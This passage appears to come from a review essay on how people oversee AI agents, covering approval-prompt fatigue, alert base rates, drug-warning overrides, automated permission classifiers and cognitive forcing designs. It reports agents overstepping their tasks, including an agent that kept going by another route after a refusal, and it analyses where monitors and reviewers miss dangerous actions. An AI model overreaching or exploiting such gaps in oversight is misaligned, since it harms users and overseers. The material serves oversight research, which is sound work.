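| Forced disclosure of data | 25% | 50% |
| Registration that looks compulsory | 40% | 25% |
| Relevant information in disguise | 20% | 33% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so single rows are weak evidence. The general improvement came largely from caution. Participants often stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, and so avoided manipulations they had not identified.

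Participants also saw less of the websites when they were overseeing the agent. They said they had noticed no manipulation in 66 percent of cases, compared with 59 percent when working alone. Several had looked only at the product the agent chose. One said, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight said they switched back and forth between the panels and often missed actions. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and Tang and colleagues think this took attention they needed for the page.

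A record of what an agent did focuses the overseer's attention on the steps the agent took. It does not show what the agent overlooked, such as a cheaper product listed two rows down, just as written reasoning seldom shows which premises it omits. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies had this problem. In the last study, all of them felt on at least one task that the agent had not searched thoroughly enough, but they could check only the facts it had found. A designer can list the options the agent passed over and the searches that returned nothing, but no one has yet measured whether this helps overseers catch more errors.

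### What developers do at work

Outside the laboratory, people seem to watch agents very little. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them from one company. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, barred the agent from deleting certain things, worked out a plan with it and split the job into small pieces. They rarely followed its reasoning or actions live, and most of their remaining oversight was reviewing the finished code.

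That review was hard because the developers had not written the code and had to reread all of it after each correction, which could change other parts. One developer still read and approved every line, since colleagues relied on him to know how the code worked. Others let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Between these extremes, Dhanorkar and colleagues found four shortcuts: assuming the agent had followed its plan, treating passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimming, and trusting the agent in areas the developer didn't know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit."

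These shortcuts may be necessary, as the researchers say, because the systems are too fast and complex to follow, but the controlled studies suggest that they let people miss errors. Participants who judged an answer by its plan often accepted wrong ones, and the silent defects passed every test the programmers had to run. The programmers who did best on those defects knew the language well, so people who trust an agent with unfamiliar work are relying on it where their own checks are weakest.

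The developers interviewed also had an easier job than many overseers now have. Their agents worked on fairly small tasks, and the researchers think this is why the developers could do without live monitoring. Current agents often work through tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

### More output than anyone can read

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Reading everything their agents wrote would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Hochstein (2026) explains in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that this estimate starts from the average number of tokens an agent produces per session. The estimate covers only reading, so opening files to check whether the agent described them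 accurately would take longer.

Agents also spend much of their time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention*, reports that 80 percent of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for human input. Hochstein points out that the study does not cover whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. This matters for oversight because a company that treats the waiting as waste will press its staff to answer sooner, and the easiest way to do that is to read less. Anthropic makes these agents and uses them more heavily than most firms do, so the figures are probably not yet typical but show what other firms will see later. According to Wilmers and colleagues, employees have responded with "meta-work", building tools that make the agents' activity visible and monitoring the pipelines the agents run in.

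Another response is to assign people to read the records. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who did this for three months alongside their teaching. The tutors had to read at least five conversations a week between the 159 students in a statistics course and the course's AI assistant, and comment on the assistant's behaviour. They found the load manageable but the work repetitive and "like a chore". They disagreed about what counted as a mistake, and their own judgements were sometimes inconsistent. One tutor realised they had criticised something in one chat that had seemed right in another.

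Above all, the tutors could not tell whether their comments changed anything. For most of the term the comments changed nothing, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before students saw any changes based on them. After two months the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant once. They also changed the tutors' display so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another, message students and receive feedback on their own comments. The tutors liked the filter and the sharing, and all but one rated their sense of mastery higher than before. But they still doubted whether the reviewing mattered, and Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for a missing link between an overseer's comments and the system's behaviour.

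The study did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught, so it cannot show whether more interesting work is also more accurate. The popular filter could even do harm, because tutors used it to pick the most stimulating conversations. If every tutor does that, nobody will read the dull ones or catch the mistakes in them. Including some randomly chosen conversations in each tutor's queue would guard against this.

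### Reports that link back to the trace

If nobody can read the whole trace, a program can produce a map of it. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe one such program in *Transect*, which the UK AI Security Institute developed for people who evaluate AI models. Their example is a run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 tried to write a machine-learning paper. The agent and the 79 sub-agents to which it delegated parts of the work generated almost 13 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, reading them all would take about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks.

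Transect shows such a run on a timeline with several layers. Some layers come from the record, such as when a human operator sent a message, when the agent launched a sub-agent and how many tokens each step used. For other layers, a language model gives each step a label from a list the evaluators defined, such as "debugging" or "writing up". Reviewers can click a label or event to see the source text. Like the last Magentic-UI display, Transect links an overview to the details, but its overview describes what the agent was doing and does not judge whether the agent met the requirements.

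In the example, the timeline showed that only two of the main agent's 580 outputs were labelled as forming hypotheses, while reviewing and writing the manuscript used most of the tokens. Someone reading the raw text might have had a vague impression that the agent had few ideas, but the report gives a count that others can check. Pilditch and colleagues add that the labelling model may have missed hypotheses, because it had to choose one label per output even when the agent was doing several things.

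The program looks more thoroughly tested than it is. The researchers' demonstration covers only one run. The labelling model went through that run five times and gave about 82 percent of the outputs the same label every time. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, since the model could misread a step the same way all five times. The researchers acknowledge that checking accuracy would require comparing the labels with those of human experts, which they have not yet done. The labels for sub-agents need particular caution because they describe what the main agent told each sub-agent to do, which may differ from what the sub-agent did. A reviewer who relies on them could make the same mistake as the participant who believed the pizza log.

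There is also no study of whether reviewers catch more errors with such a report than with the raw trace and a search box. The links let people check a label against its source, but only if they open them. In the second Magentic-UI study, several participants did not open all the screenshots behind a piece of evidence, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed information. A fair trial would plant errors in a long run, including some in steps that the labelling model describes wrongly, and count how many of them reviewers find with each display.

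## Approval prompts and alerts

Nobody can read everything an agent does, so most oversight systems select moments for a person to review, using approval prompts or alerts from an automated monitor. How well either works depends on how many arrive and how many of them matter. A designer can estimate both numbers before building the system.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor that catches 90 percent of the harmful actions and flags 1 percent of the harmless ones would raise nine real alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Reviewing them at three minutes each would take about 50 hours, a full day's work for more than six people. The company could instead raise the monitor's threshold so that it catches only 70 percent of harmful actions but flags only 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

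| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions flagged, of 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Harmless actions flagged, of 99,990 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Hours of review a day | 50 | 5 |
| Real alerts that reviewers confirm (assumed) | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 2.7 | 5.6 |

With the high threshold, the company stops twice as much harm for a tenth of the work. The monitor distinguishes harmful actions from harmless ones equally well at both settings (d′ is about 3.6), so the whole gain comes from reviewers confirming a larger share of the real alerts when they have fewer to review. But both confirmation rates are assumed. The low threshold would stop more harm if reviewers could confirm more than 62 percent of its real alerts despite the heavier load.

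The number of false alerts does not depend on any such assumption. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of computer security research, credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector produces too many false alarms when real attacks are rare. People who overlook this, an error called the base-rate fallacy, hear "1 percent false alarms" and expect nearly every alert to be real, but in this case 99 in 100 are false.

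It is harder to say how much reviewers' performance falls under load. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20 percent. The reviewer could receive up to 125 actions by a coding agent, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. When the reviewer made no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and received all 125 actions, 57 percent of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42 percent when the reviewer received only the riskiest 64 percent of actions. Turan stresses that these results follow from the assumed fatigue and are not findings about real people.

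The same formula can replace the guesses in the table. A single reviewer who stays fresh for 50 reviews would confirm about 72 percent of real alerts with the high threshold and 26 percent with the low one, though the low threshold would require 50 hours of review a day, more than one person can work. If ten people shared the low threshold's alerts, each would see about 100 and confirm 75 percent of the real ones. Together they would stop 6.8 harmful actions a day, compared with 5.0 for one person using the high threshold. A company that can afford ten reviewers might therefore do better with the low threshold, but it would pay for 45 more hours of work a day to stop 1.8 more harmful actions. The formula also ignores the share of alerts that are real, and the experiments on long watches suggest that people miss more when targets are rarer.

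In another simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) compared several rules for when an agent should ask for approval. The ranking of the rules changed with the assumptions about how quickly people tire, which is a reason not to trust any one fatigue curve. Asking less often helped only when the remaining prompts were the important ones.

### Drug warnings

Hospitals have collected data on alerts for over twenty years. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn of an allergy, a bad interaction with another drug or too high a dose. The doctor can change the order or override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46 and 96 percent of warnings.

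Overriding a warning can be appropriate. In many of the studies, pharmacists or doctors reviewed patients' records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and the share they approved ranged from 29 to 100 percent. One study in the review, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatient prescribing from 2009 to 2011, and its results show why the override rate is a poor guide. The last column is calculated from the other two.

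| Subject of the warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Warnings wrongly overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% | 53% |
| Patient's age | 79% | 39% | 48% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney warnings equally often. They were nearly always right to override the allergy warnings, which wasted their time, but usually wrong to override the kidney warnings, so patients received drugs or doses that they probably should not have. A hospital that looked only at override rates could not tell these two problems apart, and switching off the most frequently overridden warnings would have removed some of the most useful ones.

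Judgements of which overrides were appropriate also vary widely. For drug interactions, the share judged appropriate ranged from none to 95 percent across studies. Doctors' most common reasons for overriding included "will monitor", which is a good reason only if someone then does the monitoring. All five of the studies that looked for harm to patients linked inappropriate overrides to more harm.

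Even when software filters out trivial warnings, doctors still override some of the remaining ones inappropriately. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 drug interaction warnings in primary care practices whose software had already screened out many unimportant ones. Doctors accepted 40 percent. The researchers then checked 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode most often and found 68 percent appropriate. Among the rest, the most common risk was a sharp fall in blood pressure. Override rates have not fallen everywhere since then. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92 percent of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020.

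These figures show that doctors dismiss most warnings, but they don't show that alert fatigue is the reason. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, another review, describes a study by Topaz and colleagues at two large medical centres, where overrides of allergy warnings rose from 83.3 percent in 2004 to 87.6 percent in 2013. Fatigue would produce such a rise, but so would warnings that were increasingly irrelevant.

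A trial is better evidence because researchers change the warnings and measure the effect on prescribing. Nine Dutch intensive care units switched, at randomly assigned times, to a system that warned only about drug combinations considered high-risk for their patients, and the number of high-risk combinations they gave fell by 12 percent. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) also reports that monitoring improved when doctors could not avoid such a combination, and that patients' stays became shorter. But only five of the nine units already had interaction warnings, so part of the improvement may come from introducing warnings where there had been none.

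Poly and colleagues suggest cutting first the types of warning that doctors usually override for good reason, such as allergy warnings, and ranking warnings by potential harm. The most serious warnings could then be hard stops, which doctors can't simply click away. Poly and colleagues cite evidence that hard stops may reduce inappropriate overrides, but they advise hospitals to use them carefully. If every warning were a hard stop, doctors would presumably look for a quick way past them too.

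### Security alerts

Security analysts, who watch a company's network for attacks, have a similar problem with an even lower base rate. They distinguish two kinds of useless alert. In a false alarm, the detector reports something that didn't happen. In a benign trigger, the detector correctly matches a pattern, such as outdated software, that the company already knows about and has decided to accept. Agents produce many benign triggers. For example, a monitor that flags every deleted folder also flags deletions the user may have requested.

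*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how false alarms affect the people who sort alerts. Its 51 participants judged whether simulated alarms were real. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86 percent were false for the other. The second group worked 40 percent more slowly, and its precision, the share of alarms judged real that were in fact real, was 47 percent lower. The groups did not differ significantly in sensitivity, which in security research usually means the share of real alarms that people correctly identify.

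A higher share of false alarms can lower precision even when analysts judge as well as before, so the fall in precision does not by itself show fatigue. Suppose analysts call 80 percent of real alarms real, and also call 20 percent of false alarms real. If half the alarms are false, their precision is 80 percent. If 86 percent are false, it falls to 39 percent. The slower work is harder to explain without fatigue. However, the experiment had only 51 people, so it could easily have missed a moderate drop in the catch rate.

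### What people approve

Approval prompts go to the person who gave the agent its task, and that person approves nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But users rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent showed them.

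Anthropic takes the difference between the two rates as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex. That may well be true, but the rates can't establish it. Most commands are harmless, and if one in 10,000 were harmful, a reviewer who refused only the harmful ones would approve 99.99 percent. Users can also reject a plan for reasons unrelated to danger, such as when it solves the wrong problem or uses a library they dislike. To find out whether people examine plans more carefully than commands, researchers would have to plant equally serious errors in both and compare how often people catch them.

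People's settings suggest that prompts annoy them. Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts disabled. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating approvals as preferences. Someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or behind schedule, so a tool that learns from those clicks could grant permissions the user never wanted. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent, either. One interviewee refused several requests, saw the agent carry on by another route and could not tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

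Many prompts also give people little to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, found that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. A command that runs a script looks routine, but the script could do anything. Reading the line takes little effort, but the chance that it reveals a problem is close to zero. The person would have to open the script to find one.

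*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents and users' files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt had shown the command but not what it would do to the files. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts push people to allow everything. Incident reports can't show how often prompts prevented harm, because people rarely report commands they refused.

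### An experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out what people miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to work with the agent in a coding study. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check.

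The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 percent), while auto mode blocked 937 (89 percent). The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding human review to auto mode would have caught six more commands in this test, raising the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. Human review helps most when people catch errors that the program misses. These testers rarely did, refusing only 5 percent of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with about 15 percent of those it blocked.

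Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed the same. The drop looks like alert fatigue, but part of it could come from a larger share of careless testers in the late figure, since someone who approves everything at a glance may reach 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads them. Knowing how the timing of the dangerous command was chosen would help settle this, but Anthropic's article does not include that detail.

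Testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, when they had seen few prompts and were not yet fatigued. Perhaps they had brought the habit of approving from their own work, or could not recognise the danger, or did not care. Shorter sessions or more breaks could at best bring them back to this starting point, where they stopped only 17 percent of dangerous commands.

The paid testers had some reason not to care, since the code was not theirs and nothing they valued could be deleted. A developer working on her company's database has more to lose and probably knows which folders matter, so she might refuse more often. But Johnson's experiment on diagnosis showed that higher stakes do not reliably make people more careful, and a developer with a deadline may be in more of a hurry than a paid tester. The 13.6 percent figure is best read as evidence that people can miss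 nearly everything in a realistic stream of prompts, not as an estimate of how much any particular team misses.

A more basic problem with the 89 percent figure is that Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or auto mode in this test, so nobody can calculate d′ or tell how much of the gap comes from auto mode's greater readiness to block. That readiness is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the gap is so large and auto mode blocks few harmless actions in ordinary use. The result also depends on the commands chosen, which were all clearly dangerous.

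### People who refuse more often

People can be selective about which of an AI assistant's actions they approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling. One group had to approve or block each action. They blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary actions, which gives a d′ of about 1.8.

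Several things made this easier than the coding study. The prompts described each action in plain language and named the data, recipient or amount of money involved, so people could judge them without technical knowledge. More than a third of the actions were overreach, and the session took only about 11 minutes. However, some approvals may not have been mistakes. Of the 34 people in this group, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even if they had not asked for it.

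Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of prompts. For a second group, a model approved eight harmless actions by itself and referred the other ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the overreach, so fewer and better-chosen prompts did not make them stricter. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreach the assistant asked about, and blocked only about 40 percent of overreach overall. Some of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison a little.

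This result is a reason not to assume that people will automatically give each prompt more attention when there are fewer. But 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone, so the experiment could not show the main benefit designers expect from fewer prompts. Testing for that benefit would require sessions with hundreds of actions.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how harmful the agent's actions were and how clearly the user had asked for them. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions in which people approved actions themselves, and in 2.4 percent of those that used auto mode.

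This comparison avoids the artificial setting of the experiment because the code and the damage were real, but it covers only flagged sessions. The article does not report how many sessions of each kind there were or what share the systems flagged. If 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions were flagged, the published percentages would mean about six harmful sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and about seven with auto mode. If the flagging rates were equal, auto mode would be clearly safer.

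Users also chose their own mode. Someone about to change a live database might switch to manual approval because the job is dangerous, and that danger would make a harmful session more likely in either mode. Anthropic could address both problems by randomly assigning modes to willing users and counting harm across all their sessions.

### How often the automated check is wrong

The March article gives the false-alarm figures that the August experiment lacks. Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Another language model, acting as a classifier, judges most other actions in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons at more length about only the actions the first has flagged. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't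 persuade it with a justification as it might persuade a person.

On 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the first stage flagged 8.5 percent of the harmless ones, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 percent. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone too far, however, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6 percent to 17 percent. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be about 9 to 30 percent. The cases also leave out anything nobody noticed, because they came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

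In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a code change does not authorise it to overwrite the project's shared history. People probably make the same mistake when they approve a dangerous command because it seems to be part of the job they asked for.

A false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent would mean 400 false alerts a day in the company with 100,000 daily actions, alongside about eight real ones. A person would need 20 hours to review them all. Auto mode avoids most of this work by sending its refusals back to the agent, which looks for a safer way to do the job. After a false alarm, the agent has to retry, but no person has to review it. The user hears about a refusal only if the agent asks, or after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

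An outside test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the request left open which files or systems the agent could touch. Of the actions that went too far, 81 percent got through, partly because over a third of actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which the classifier does not check. But even among the 160 actions it did check, the classifier blocked 29.7 percent of those that went too far and 31.9 percent of those that did not, which is no better than chance (a d′ of about zero).

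Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the different workload, not to a contradiction. They chose ambiguous tasks on purpose, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. Still, their result limits how widely the 89 percent figure applies. Auto mode does well when a command is plainly dangerous but may do badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. An overseer who knows what the user meant could have an advantage in those cases, but no published test has compared people and auto mode on such tasks.

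The August announcement persuaded some outsiders that constant prompts won't keep people safe. One of them is Willison (2026), a programmer who writes widely about AI tools. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, he also points out that auto mode let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation, especially of its resistance to attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode. But only 0.09 percent succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test hardly measures what auto mode's check adds. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

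Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, but its product has largely stopped asking them to approve other actions. The product's documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, lists auto mode as the default for interactive terminal sessions in recent versions. Many developers will now see a prompt mainly when the agent has run into repeated refusals. These prompts should be rarer and more often worth reading than the old ones, which should help people judge them, but neither of Anthropic's articles reports how well people do.

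## Ways to keep reviewers attentive and independent

Even a rare, well-chosen prompt achieves little if the reviewer approves it without thinking. Some remedies change how reviewers see the AI's answer, and others change their training or working day.

### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people at the moment of decision so that they have to think about the case. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to complete a checklist or rule out an alternative before settling on a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether these functions also work for people who get advice from an AI.

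Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once, with or without a note of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they had to click to see the suggestion, answer first and then revise, or wait 30 seconds. Another condition had no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, and the table gives the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

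| | No AI | AI's answer shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, with no significant differences among them, but people using them still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. For the complete swap, which also required the best replacement, the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestion fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

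Overall accuracy barely changed, because people with forcing designs also seem to have made less use of good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, about 67 percent of them chose correctly, compared with 72 percent of those who saw its answer at once. That gap is small and uncertain, but it matters when errors are rare. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was wrong one time in a hundred, a missed error would have to do about 26 times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer for forcing to be worthwhile. Forcing would then be clearly worthwhile where a missed error could delete a database, but not where it would only leave a clumsy sentence.

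People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted and liked them slightly less, but these differences weren't statistically significant. People who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that lets its staff vote on a display could choose the one that protects them least.

Buçinca and colleagues also tested whether the benefit depended on need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of correct complete swaps from 2 to 11 percent among people who scored high on this trait. Among low scorers, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which was not significant. But both groups improved by similar amounts on the choice of ingredient alone, so the difference in benefit depends on the measure.

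### Later tests of cognitive forcing

In their 2026 review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods with a positive influence on reliance, but other recent results are less encouraging.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people whether two photographs showed the same man. Their AI was right for 92.5 percent of the pairs. When 80 participants could choose whether to see its verdict, they asked for it on 27 percent of pairs, and their overall accuracy was no better than when it always appeared. They tended to follow the verdicts they asked for. When they did not ask, they avoided some of the AI's errors but made more mistakes on pairs the AI judged correctly.

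In another of the experiments, 86 people answered first and saw the AI's verdict only if it disagreed with them. They were right 93.2 percent of the time, not significantly different from the 92.3 percent when the verdict appeared at once. But the published percentages imply that they avoided only about 62 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 72 percent when they saw the verdict immediately. They also rejected fewer of its correct verdicts. If rejecting a verdict counts as a flag, sensitivity (d′) was about 2 in both conditions, and answering first made people more reluctant to overrule the AI.

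Kokje and colleagues attribute the lower catch rate to people making the same mistakes as the AI. On about a quarter of the AI's errors, participants had already given the same wrong answer, so they saw no disagreement message to make them look again. This can't be the whole explanation, because people who see the AI's verdict immediately can also make the same mistakes as the AI. On another 12 percent of the errors, participants first answered correctly and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. A message shown only when the two disagree may feel like a correction, even to participants who had been warned that the AI could be wrong.

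People who oversee agents more often review a plan than a single verdict. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The plans for three of the tasks contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step, a second had to consider what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

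People who were asked about assumptions accepted significantly fewer of the faulty plans than people who were asked the "what if" question, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Ghosh and colleagues found that the assumptions question was associated with less accurate feedback than no question. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment gives designers little reason to choose either question. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, although those who answered it accepted the most errors.

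Another kind of forcing gives people part of an explanation and leaves them to work out the rest. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), Sander de Jong and colleagues tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the argument that people check answers when checking takes little effort. If a full explanation lets them verify an answer quickly, hiding part of it makes checking harder.

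Forcing can also fail altogether. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which an AI's recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and none of three forcing designs reduced that bias.

These methods take more time as the number of decisions grows. A 30-second wait before each of 100 prompts would take 50 minutes of a developer's day. Designers could reduce this time by slowing people down only when they seem too trusting. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that a ten-second pause after the AI's recommendation, imposed only when a person's trust was above 8 out of 10, reduced inappropriate reliance and improved final decisions. A working tool would need to measure its user's trust, and asking the user adds another interruption.

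Researchers have mostly tested forcing in single sessions, as de Jong noted in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026). He expects that people who meet the same question every day may learn to answer it without thinking, as they learn to dismiss warnings. If so, a one-hour study is weak evidence of how people will respond to the two-hundredth prompt.

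### Evidence for and against, without a recommendation

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller argues that cognitive forcing doesn't solve the main problem, which is that the system explains only the option it recommends, even when it delays the recommendation. He proposed "evaluative AI", which makes no recommendation but narrows the choice to the most likely options and lets the person call up evidence for and against each. A doctor might see that diseases A and C are both plausible, along with the symptoms that support and contradict each one.

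*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) tested the central part of this idea with 375 people in Germany. Each participant read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four individuals and estimated the chance that each earned more than the median income. The score is the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent would score 0.25, and the AI scored 0.178.

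| What people saw | Score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group scored worst, but the differences were not statistically significant, and four estimates per person is a noisy measure. The extra time was statistically significant. Only 57 of the group's 91 members opened the evidence in every round, so part of the problem may be that people didn't want it.

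Kornowicz also describes an experiment by Le and colleagues with the opposite result. Their participants classified house prices as low, medium or high, and made better decisions with evidence about each option than with a recommendation, without taking longer. The houses had six features, compared with 20 in Kornowicz's experiment, and some evidence appeared by default. Neither study tested experts or the important, infrequent decisions that Miller had in mind. Anthropic's researchers suggested a similar remedy for their analysts, with the agent arguing for each option. Kornowicz's result is a good reason to test this before relying on it, because people may not read the second argument.

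A simpler change is to have the AI report what it found without saying what to do. MIT EECS's *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions* describes an experiment in which people decided how to respond to emergency calls after getting advice from an AI that could be biased. The AI's bias strongly influenced them when it told them to call the police or get medical help, but they kept to their own, unbiased decisions when it only flagged a risk of violence. An automated monitor for chatbot transcripts could similarly display "mentions an overdose" instead of "escalate". However, if people find a flag easier to ignore, it may also help them less when it is right.

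### Practising on the AI's mistakes

People might also learn to spot an AI's errors by examining some of its work in detail. *To Err Is AI!* (Bharos, 2022), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested this with 234 people who judged whether reviews were deceptive, helped by an AI that highlighted words. In a debugging exercise, participants corrected faulty highlights and then saw how well they had done. Bharos expected this to help them tell good advice from bad. They relied on the AI less afterwards, but not more appropriately.

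He suggests that seeing the AI's weaknesses early may have put people off it. The exercise taught them that the AI makes mistakes, but apparently not how to recognise one in the next review. Outside the exercise, they never found out whether their judgements were right. Dissanayake's programmers, by contrast, saw their results halfway through and chose better checks afterwards.

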